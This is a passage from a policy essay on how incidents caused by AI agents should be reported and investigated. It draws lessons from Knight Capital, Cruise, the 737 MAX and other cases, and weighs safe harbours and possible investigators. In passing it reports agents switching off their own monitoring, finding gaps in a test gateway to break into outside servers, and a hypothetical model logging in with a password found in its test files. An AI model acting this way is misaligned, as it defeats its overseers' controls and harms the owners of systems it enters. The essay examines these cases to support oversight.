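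CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, but many commenters wanted it to cover fewer organisations, require less work and match other federal rules more closely. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the delays partly to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

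The rule would do little to reveal control incidents. It would mainly apply to the organisation attacked, which may not have noticed that an agent was involved or know whose it was. On CISA's new voluntary form, published in November, organisations report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and describe what happened using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A victim of the Hugging Face attack could complete the form fairly easily, but a company whose agent had switched off its own monitoring would struggle to find a category that fit.

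### Two investigators under threat

President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its supporters compared it to the NTSB, but it was much weaker. Its members, who were officials and company security experts, served part-time, and it could not force anyone to hand over evidence. Biden had ordered it to review the SolarWinds attack first, but it never did.

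The board still did useful work. In its first report, in July 2022, it warned that unpatched copies of the Log4j software could remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2024 it examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's servers. It found that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, which showed that a board with industry members could criticise one of the biggest technology companies.

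In January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into several American telephone companies, and it never published its findings. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could disband it without asking Congress.

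England's patient safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, has a better legal foundation but may also disappear. It is modelled on Britain's air accident investigators. Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) explains that the investigator keeps evidence confidential and, unlike the Care Quality Commission, England's health care regulator, does not penalise hospitals. The Health Bill would abolish the investigator and transfer its work to the commission, with an "internal wall" to protect the evidence.

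The government's assessment, *Transferring the Health Services Safety Investigations Body to the Care Quality Commission*, presents the merger as a way to clarify who is responsible for what. A committee of MPs debated the merger in July 2026, and TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* records an amendment that would have kept oversight of the investigations independent of the commission. The commission has warned that the merger could leave it arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*.

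An AI investigator created by executive order could disappear as quickly as the cyber board did. A statute would protect it better, because a government would need new legislation to close it. But legislation can also merge an investigator with a regulator, and investigative staff might then have to examine their own employer's mistakes. Nurses or engineers who had spoken to the investigator in confidence would have to trust internal barriers to keep their evidence from the regulatory staff who can punish them.

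## How have laws controlled machines that already act on their own?

In share trading and driving, where software already acts without waiting for a person, governments have required controls that work before or during an accident, as well as reports and investigations afterwards. Older laws on trains, steam boilers and aircraft rely on several of the same controls.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

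On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fault lay in its order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the customer had all the shares. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the failure back nine years in its order against the firm, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

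1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They did not retest Power Peg without it.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router. The software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
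4. On 1 August customers' orders set that switch. Seven servers ran the new software. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept on buying and selling.

The eighth server turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Starting an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed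 the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

### What the law already required

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident when it adopted its market access rule in November 2010. It gave the example of a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would enter $720 million of orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also describes "naked" access, in which a broker let customers trade under its identifier without checking their orders. The broker was legally responsible for those orders but might not know about them.

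The federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) ended naked access by requiring brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate. The broker must control these checks directly, with narrow exceptions. Every year, the broker must review them and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

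The law was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight had been breaking it for about a year. No official had to approve a broker's controls in advance. Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's March 2012 certificate contained a drafting error that he did not notice, and it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

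Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send wrong orders too. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it restarted its hacking tests after the outage of July 2026.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. It did not have to prove that anyone meant to disrupt the market, because failing to have adequate controls was itself a violation. A similar rule for AI developers would avoid the need to prove intent, which makes computer-crime law hard to apply to AI agents.

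The payment was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the loss was a far harsher punishment. Knight merged with another trading firm the year after the loss. AI developers have less financial incentive to prevent break-ins by their agents than Knight had to prevent its own losses, because much of the cost of a break-in falls on the company whose servers the agent enters.

### Circuit breakers and kill functions

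While the market access rule applies to each broker separately, market-wide circuit breakers halt trading for everyone. US exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, all trading in US shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

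Regulators have had to correct the triggers for halting stock trading several times. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts that the first triggers were fixed numbers of points, which amounted to smaller percentage falls as share prices rose. The first halt, in 1997, came after a decline of only 4.5%. Regulators then set the lowest trigger at 10%, but the market dropped 9% in the "flash crash" of May 2010 and quickly rebounded without reaching it.

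The circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. More than 9,000 shares and similar securities stopped on time, although about 5,000 options trades went through late and had no effect. The New York Stock Exchange argued that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for that inconclusive, but it saw no sign of harm and made the rules permanent. The breakers would not have helped Knight, because its errors pushed individual shares up and down without bringing the whole index down by 7%.

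The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires each firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could stop a faulty program only by cancelling all of the firm's orders. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions in their account were coming from.

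*Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm may provide this "kill functionality" through a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw every order at once. Exchanges need a kill function too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) has them cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member's own systems cannot do so or a regulator has suspended the member.

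Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty program could send new orders a moment later. The EU regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to switch the program off. Before release, they must test it in an environment separate from the live market, limit how much it may trade, and have a designated person approve it. No regulation required a separate test environment for the AI hacking tests of 2026.

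Firms and national authorities have applied the European rules unevenly. In February 2026 ESMA (2026) published guidance for national supervisors because their practices differed on pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* links ESMA's earlier review of those controls to a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but before the trader cancelled the rest, about $1.4 billion of shares were sold, which was enough to cause the crash.

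### Crash reports from driverless cars

Since June 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

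Companies must report a crash only if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an inflated airbag or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report lesser crashes monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

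The order requires reports of far less serious harm than California's AI law does. It also covers prototypes, whereas the EU's AI rules may exempt a model that its developer never plans to sell. The deadline starts when a company first hears of a crash, even through a news story or complaint it has not verified. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have waited to finish its own inquiry before telling Australia about the Medicare portal.

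The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Previously, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and file a report every month even if they had nothing new to report. The new administration kept the order's basic structure, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that it would repeal the order. The amended order lasts until April 2028, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes a plan to replace it with a permanent rule.

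The order has produced public data on every reported crash, but the data cannot show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains why. Companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous. The AI incident databases have the same two problems.

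Some crashes still appear more than once, and companies have sometimes confused the two kinds of system. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential, though it is often the only part of the report that explains what the car did.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

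On 3 October Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but a technical problem kept the part showing the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the written reports Cruise filed that day and on 11 October did not mention the dragging. It first appeared in a report on 3 November.

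By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, effective immediately. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites rules that allow the department to act if vehicles are unsafe for the public or if a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It stopped driverless operations across the country and, according to Fortune (2024), recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

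The financial penalties came about a year later and were small. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and agreed to extra reporting for at least two years, including the number of cars and the miles they drove in each ZIP code. NHTSA's general order does not require mileage figures. In November Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. It agreed to pay another $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The following month General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

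The two payments came to $2 million, a minor expense for General Motors, but losing the permit ended the service in San Francisco at once. California had a permit to withdraw because it had passed its law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, before any company offered driverless rides to the public. No US state or federal agency issues a comparable permit to AI developers.

The criminal charge concerned Cruise's report of the crash, not the crash itself. Prosecutors had to show what Cruise knew when it described the crash, which is much easier than proving that someone intended a machine to do harm. But the offence depended on a duty to report, and leaving out the dragging would have been much harder to prosecute if no law had required a full account.

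The crash also shows that an automatic stop can be dangerous. Pulling over was a safety manoeuvre that would have been sensible in most crashes. An emergency brake for AI agents could cause similar trouble if it stopped an agent halfway through moving a company's records or adjusting a machine. Engineers would have to work out how to stop each kind of task safely.

### Train brakes, boilers and the first insurers

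Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on British passenger trains within three months of an accident near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, that killed about 80 people in June 1889. Automatic brakes come on by themselves if carriages are disconnected from the engine. At Armagh, an excursion train had stalled on a steep hill, and its crew uncoupled the rear carriages. The brakes on those carriages worked only while connected to the engine, so the carriages rolled back down the hill into another train. Railway companies had been required to report which brakes they used since 1878, but reporting alone had not led all of them to change.

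The same principle could apply to an AI agent, whose permissions would lapse whenever its monitor stopped responding. A shutoff that someone has to trigger would not have helped in the 2026 incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

After a series of deadly boiler explosions on steamboats, the US Congress passed a weak act in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which introduced yearly pressure tests by federal inspectors and licences for engineers. On land, insurers acted earlier than most governments. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler rules only in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people.

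Neely thinks that in such cases markets generally build the safety record first, and governments then write what works into law. His examples are Lloyd's Register, which inspected ships for insurers who needed to know which ones were likely to sink, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. The pattern is real, but the steamboats show that it isn't universal. Insurance can also make owners less careful. In the 1870s the British politician Samuel Plimsoll accused shipowners of sending overloaded but well-insured ships to sea, and Parliament responded by requiring a mark on the hull to show how heavily the owner had loaded the ship.

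Fire insurers had good reason to fund tests because they had to pay for fire damage. Insurers would have the same reason to fund tests of AI agents only if victims could find out whose agent had harmed them and claim for the damage. Insurers would also need records of past losses to set their prices, and the present databases do not provide those records.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

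Brad Smith of Microsoft asked for government approval of AI models and compared it to the inspection of aircraft. The FAA first certifies an aircraft's design, after analysis, ground tests and test flights. It then certifies the factory's ability to build copies of that design, and finally each aircraft. It can withdraw any of these certificates. The US system dates from 1926 and was more than 90 years old when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

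The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but their employer wants it certified soon.

New software on the Boeing 737 MAX, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had concealed this change from the FAA staff who decided what training airline pilots needed. Airline pilots' manuals did not mention the software. In October 2018, a faulty sensor signal triggered MCAS on a flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people.

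The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Instead, it told pilots how to respond if the nose went down by itself, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash, later than most other countries, and then kept it grounded for 20 months. California also had the power to suspend Cruise, and did so 22 days after one injury.

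In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilots. It also gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate for each new MAX in 2019. It let Boeing issue some of these certificates again in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX.

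The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the reliability of an approval depends on the information behind it. Certification still has value, since other airliners that went through the same process have an excellent safety record. An AI regulator would depend on developers for information at least as heavily as the aviation regulator depended on Boeing. It would also have to decide when a changed model needs a new approval. The MCAS change revised one function of one aircraft, while developers frequently alter a model's training, tools and instructions.

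### What agents lack

| Law | Before or after disaster? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Before Knight's loss | Automatic limits; a responsible broker |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | After the 1987 crash | A stop control for the whole market |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | After the 2010 flash crash | A stop control; a responsible firm; tests that the firm runs |
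| US crash-reporting order | Before the Cruise crash | A record, with named companies responsible for it |
| California's driverless permits | Before the Cruise crash | A responsible company; a permit the state can withdraw |
| British law on train brakes | After the Armagh collision | A stop control |
| US steamboat laws | After repeated explosions | A yearly test; licensed engineers |
| US aircraft certification | Before the 737 MAX crashes | A test before use; certificates the FAA can withdraw |

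The trading rules depend on controlling access to the exchange. A program can send orders only through a member firm, under an identifier that makes the firm responsible for them, and the exchange can refuse them. A car has a number plate and an owner, and it is usually still at the scene when the police arrive. An AI agent may have no identifier and may not have to go through anyone who can block it. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell which company's model they had dealt with.

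Some agent actions do pass through a gateway. When the shop's agent tries to spend $400, the payment goes through a card network, and the shop or its bank can set a limit that the agent cannot change. A test laboratory can likewise block every connection to the outside world, which is simpler than deciding whether a share order is too large. OpenAI had such a gateway, but its agents found a gap in it. On the open internet, an agent can reach millions of sites with no common check.

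A broker's computer can also judge an order from a few numbers, such as its price and size, but an agent's request to log in to a server might be part of its job or a break-in, depending on who owns the server and what they have allowed. Power Peg repeated one mistake without looking for a way around the controls, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident searched for ways out.

A stop control is less effective if an agent has left something behind. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that had installed it.

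Brokers must keep records, and driverless-car companies must report crashes, but many organisations that run agents have no such duty. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's AI agent that answered general questions about the academic calendar. She found that the agent had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had already noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but had made no official record because nobody had ever asked them to.

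## How should incidents be reported and investigated, and by whom?

The public learned about the incidents of 2026 from the developers, companies their agents had attacked, government testers and independent researchers. None of the incidents became public through a compulsory report. In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara points to this gap and makes seven recommendations for the reporting laws of US states and the EU.

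### One near miss under GovAI's recommendations

Suppose a frontier developer is testing an unreleased model on office work. The model has to check a batch of invoices and may use the web to look up tax rates. Among the test files it finds a password for a real payroll company's server, and it tries to log in. The login fails because the password expired a week earlier, and the model finishes the job another way. With a current password, it could have read the bank details of thousands of employees.

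California's law would not require a report of the failed login, because nobody was harmed. GovAI would make near misses reportable, but how many events that covers depends on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm but didn't, which would include many trivial mistakes. The October guide from NIST and its partner agencies is narrower, because the risk must be reasonably foreseeable or imminent, but the failed login fits both definitions.

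GovAI's proposal would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The developer therefore could not leave out the login by arguing that the model was never for sale. The EU's exemption for research models leaves that argument open.

The payroll company sees only a failed login from a cloud provider's address, probably one of many that day. GovAI therefore asks for more reliable attribution, so that people can trace an agent to whoever runs it. The test network could, for example, attach a signed label to everything the agent sends out. The network would have to add the label, because the agent could leave it off. The payroll company could then report the attempt even if the developer's monitoring had missed it.

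If the developer notices the login two months later, how well it can explain what happened will depend on the data it has kept. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. SAFE, a proposed reporting framework for AI agents, could serve as a model, and more than 120 organisations back it. *what the evidence list actually defines*, by the technology company TinyFish, explains that SAFE lists nine categories of evidence, including prompts, the agent's use of tools, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish adds that such a list also affects which incidents institutions can see, because it is very hard to establish that an event happened if it left none of the listed evidence.

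The law would also need to set how long logs must be kept. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August or September, so a 90-day rule would have let it delete the evidence before then. Keeping logs for longer is also risky, because transcripts contain private data, including the password in this case.

Independent investigations would be required only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. One failed login is probably not serious enough, but if two other developers had reported agents using passwords from test files, an investigator would have good reason to examine all three cases. GovAI criticizes the 2026 investigations because their limited scope left important questions unanswered. For example, METR's terms at OpenAI excluded the first message boards.

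The developer would then have to plan a repair, and someone would have to check that it carried out the plan and that other developers learned from the incident. Here the repair might be to remove real passwords from test files and block logins from test machines. A one-sentence notice could tell other developers to search their own files.

Some companies already have a channel for such notices. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about unauthorised access to models, flaws that could compromise safety or security, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that misuses a password without instruction doesn't fit these categories well, and it is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold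 and Llerena (2026) also conclude from the Hugging Face case that the law should require more information sharing.

GovAI's other recommendation is to pilot a safe harbour for early and candid reports, which is the most contentious of the seven.

### How much protection should a candid report earn?

Suppose an engineer had warned in the spring that the test files contained real passwords, and a manager had postponed the clean-up to meet a deadline. Including this in the incident report would help other developers, who may have ignored similar warnings. But if a later test did break into the payroll company, that company's lawyers would use the same passage to show negligence. The developer could instead report only that the test data contained a credential, which would be true but much less useful to other developers.

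"Protection" can mean several things, and some cost the public much more than others.

| Protection | What the company avoids | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| No fine for what the report reveals | A regulator's penalty | Some deterrence |
| No use of the report in court | Lawyers quoting its own analysis against it | A convenient source of proof, though logs and witnesses remain |
| Confidentiality | Bad publicity | The chance to judge the company's record |
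| Immunity from lawsuits | Paying damages | Compensation for victims |

Aviation offers pilots the first of these for honest mistakes and gives companies a limited form of the second. Manufacturers lend their engineers to crash investigations even though they have no immunity from lawsuits. This suggests AI developers would not need immunity either, although aircraft makers also have to stay on good terms with the regulator that certifies their products.

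In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that disclosure rules can backfire and produce little useful information. He also thinks the prospect of litigation would make compulsory reporting hard to adopt. A representative of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, replies that a well-designed reporting system lowers the risk of litigation, because companies in court have to show they acted reasonably.

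The Future Society's argument that good records protect companies holds for a company that found a problem and fixed it promptly. It doesn't hold for the developer whose manager postponed the clean-up, because an honest report would show that the company had not acted reasonably. Other developers would probably learn the most from that report, so a system that relies on this protection will tend to miss the most valuable reports.

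The US government has taken both sides on leniency for AI companies. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" and that the government would not be their liability shield. In November the Super Intelligence Force recommended leniency for companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes this as an offer to AI companies, which could cover developers that report their own agents. But Emergent is a software company summarising an anonymous official's account of a closed meeting, so its wording can't establish who would qualify.

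Law professor Zephyr Teachout suspects that AI companies want much more than protection for reports. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she observes that they have asked for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator that handles only AI, and a federal override of state laws, all of which she thinks would free them from ordinary law. Her objection is a good reason to refuse immunity from lawsuits. It has less force against keeping a safety report out of court, because a victim could still sue, demand the logs and question the manager under oath.

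It is probably best to protect the report but leave the developer liable for its conduct. A developer that promptly reported the failed login would face no fine for it, and nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer. If a later test did break in, the payroll company could still claim damages. To keep the protection, the developer should have to preserve the evidence, tell the affected company and carry out its repair plan. It should lose the protection if it concealed something, or if it had reported the same fault before and done nothing about it.

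*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours and sanctions for misreporting. It also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The refunds would give a company a reason to keep reporting even in years when it did not fear a penalty.

A safe harbour from regulators offers companies little today because regulators have few penalties to waive. The largest developers probably fear lawsuits and bad publicity more than fines. A government that offers leniency before it creates a duty to report therefore gives up some bargaining power and may get few extra reports in return. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense because it would show whether companies report more when they have protection.

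It is also difficult for one office both to collect candid reports of mistakes and to punish those responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Paper Notes' summary of the 2025 study of reporting in nine safety-critical cases, notes that systems serving both purposes are rare. The simplest solution is two channels. Companies would send named reports of serious harm to a regulator, and reports of near misses to a body that cannot penalise them, as pilots do with NASA. SAFE does not yet offer this. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* finds that SAFE has no independent organisation to hold the data and no legal safe harbour, so companies have good reason to withhold information.

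### Trade secrets, volume and help for attackers

Companies also worry that reports will reveal how they train their models or who their customers are. In most cases the useful lesson contains no trade secret. Advice to search test files for passwords, for example, would not help a competitor build a better model. But some incidents are caused by how the model was trained. If a developer had rewarded its model for finishing tasks by any means, an investigator would need to know how the rewards worked. The developer could put those details in a confidential annex, and the investigator, not the developer, should decide what to remove from the public version.

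The number of reports is a more serious difficulty. Paper Notes cites an estimate of 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. If agents caused harm ten times a year, there would be 3,000 near misses, or about 12 each working day. NASA's system receives more than 3,000 reports in a typical fortnight. But nobody has measured the ratio for AI agents, and automated searches of transcripts could find many more near misses.

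Developers could report common near misses as quarterly totals and write full accounts only of new or especially dangerous ones. Thierer would focus reporting on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) advises governments to start with security incidents, which would include the failed login. Starting narrowly is easier to manage, but a rule limited to critical incidents would leave out most of the near misses that GovAI wants to collect.

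Reports might also help criminals by explaining how an agent got past a control. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* suggests releasing different amounts of detail to different people. The public may need to know whether the company has paused access to the model, why there is an investigation, who is running it and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would see much more. Instructions that someone could copy would go only to people who need them for their work and can keep them secure. Anyone who keeps information secret would have to identify a specific risk and accept a later review. Security researchers treat software flaws in a similar way. The later review matters because companies could otherwise keep citing the risk of attacks as a reason to disclose nothing.

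### Who should investigate?

An investigator needs to be independent of the company, with access to its records and staff and enough power to insist on both. The possible investigators differ greatly in these respects.

| Investigator | Independence | Access | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board on the aviation model | High, if a statute protects it | Would need a legal right to logs, staff and models | Obtain evidence, publish findings, make recommendations |
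| Government testing institutes | Depends on the government of the day | Good technical access, mostly by agreement | Few over companies |
| Single statutory oversight body | High from companies, lower when its own decisions are at issue | Whatever Parliament grants | Could include penalties |
| Evaluators that companies admit | Limited, because the company sets the terms | Often the best | None |
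| Insurers | Their own money is at risk, but developers are their customers | Through the insurance contract | Raise premiums or refuse cover |

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a safety board for algorithms in 2016, modeled on the NTSB. He wanted independent reviews before use, continuous monitoring and investigations after failures. A single board that did all three could end up investigating a system it had reviewed, and Congress separated the NTSB from the transport department because of this kind of conflict. CSET later recommended an independent agency limited to investigating significant AI incidents and making recommendations, which is closer to the NTSB's role.

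The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would supply some of what an investigating board needs. It would require certain large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents, according to the software company RadarFirst. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the bill's core parts as transparency requirements, audits, incident reporting, an emergency authority and limits on state laws. The list does not include an investigating board. Without one, the government would receive more reports but might still have to rely on the developer's explanation of what caused an incident.

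A board would also need the right to run the model again, which METR did not have for the main model in the Hugging Face case.

Government testing institutes already have people who can do this work, but they are less independent. The US centre, an office of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff in that position might find it hard to criticise a company the president favours, and a company he dislikes might not trust their findings. The centre also tests models before release, so it could have to explain why it missed a fault. Britain's institute would have had the same difficulty in August, when the agent misbehaved during one of the institute's own tests.

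Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a "single, independent AI oversight body" with a statutory basis, according to the International Bar Association. The committee was responding mainly to deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, not to agents that break into servers. A single body would be easier for the public to find, and a statute would make it harder for ministers to close. But if it both set the rules and investigated failures, it would need a separate investigation branch to avoid judging its own work. Shaffer Shane proposed a cheaper option in 2024, in which the UK's science and technology department would build its own capacity to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This would be quicker to set up but would leave investigators under a minister who may also be trying to attract AI companies.

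Evaluators that companies invite can start at once, and they often see more than an outsider would. The six signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement also covers controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a good auditor could treat the failed login as a warning. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board review by the end of January.

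In a more formal version, the state would license private organisations that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay the people who judge them. A strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. Government licensing would limit this only if officials noticed which certifiers were lenient and withdrew their licences.

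The article argues instead for requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay for it. It cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars. It also argues that courts are a poor substitute, because most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Its members would risk their own money on one another's safety, so they would have a reason to enforce standards and review one another's incidents.

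This could give AI developers a shared financial interest, which nuclear operators have and they lack. It would work less well for near misses, because a failed login produces no claim and the insurer would hear about it only if the policy required a report. The members are also close competitors and might prefer to keep embarrassing findings among themselves. An insurer could therefore add pressure for safety, but the public would still need an investigator who is required to publish findings.

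None of these candidates combines independence, access and legal power today. A statute could give a small board the powers it needs, and the board could borrow technical staff from the testing institutes, much as the NTSB borrows engineers from manufacturers. Evaluators already inside a company could secure the evidence until the board arrived.

### Open models and the businesses that run agents

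GovAI's recommendations mainly concern frontier developers. If the shop from the earlier example ran its agent with an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would never learn of the blocked $400 payment, so requiring only developers to report incidents would miss it.

In their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang criticise New York's RAISE Act for deciding which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them. They would look instead at how independently an agent acts, where it works and which tools it has. The rules could then cover an agent that runs on a small model but can make payments, while a much larger model that only answers questions might be exempt.

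In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves from one device to the next. No developer would have transcripts of such an attack, and a criminal who released the worm would not report it, so investigators would have to rely on the owners of infected computers.

Extending the duty to everyone who uses an agent would heavily burden small businesses. The company that sold the shop its agent software could file the report for it, using logs the software saves automatically. The law could also restrict the duty to agents with certain permissions, such as spending money or deleting customers' records. Matias and Zhang also want strong rules on conflicts of interest, which would matter here because a software seller may prefer to blame the shop's settings.

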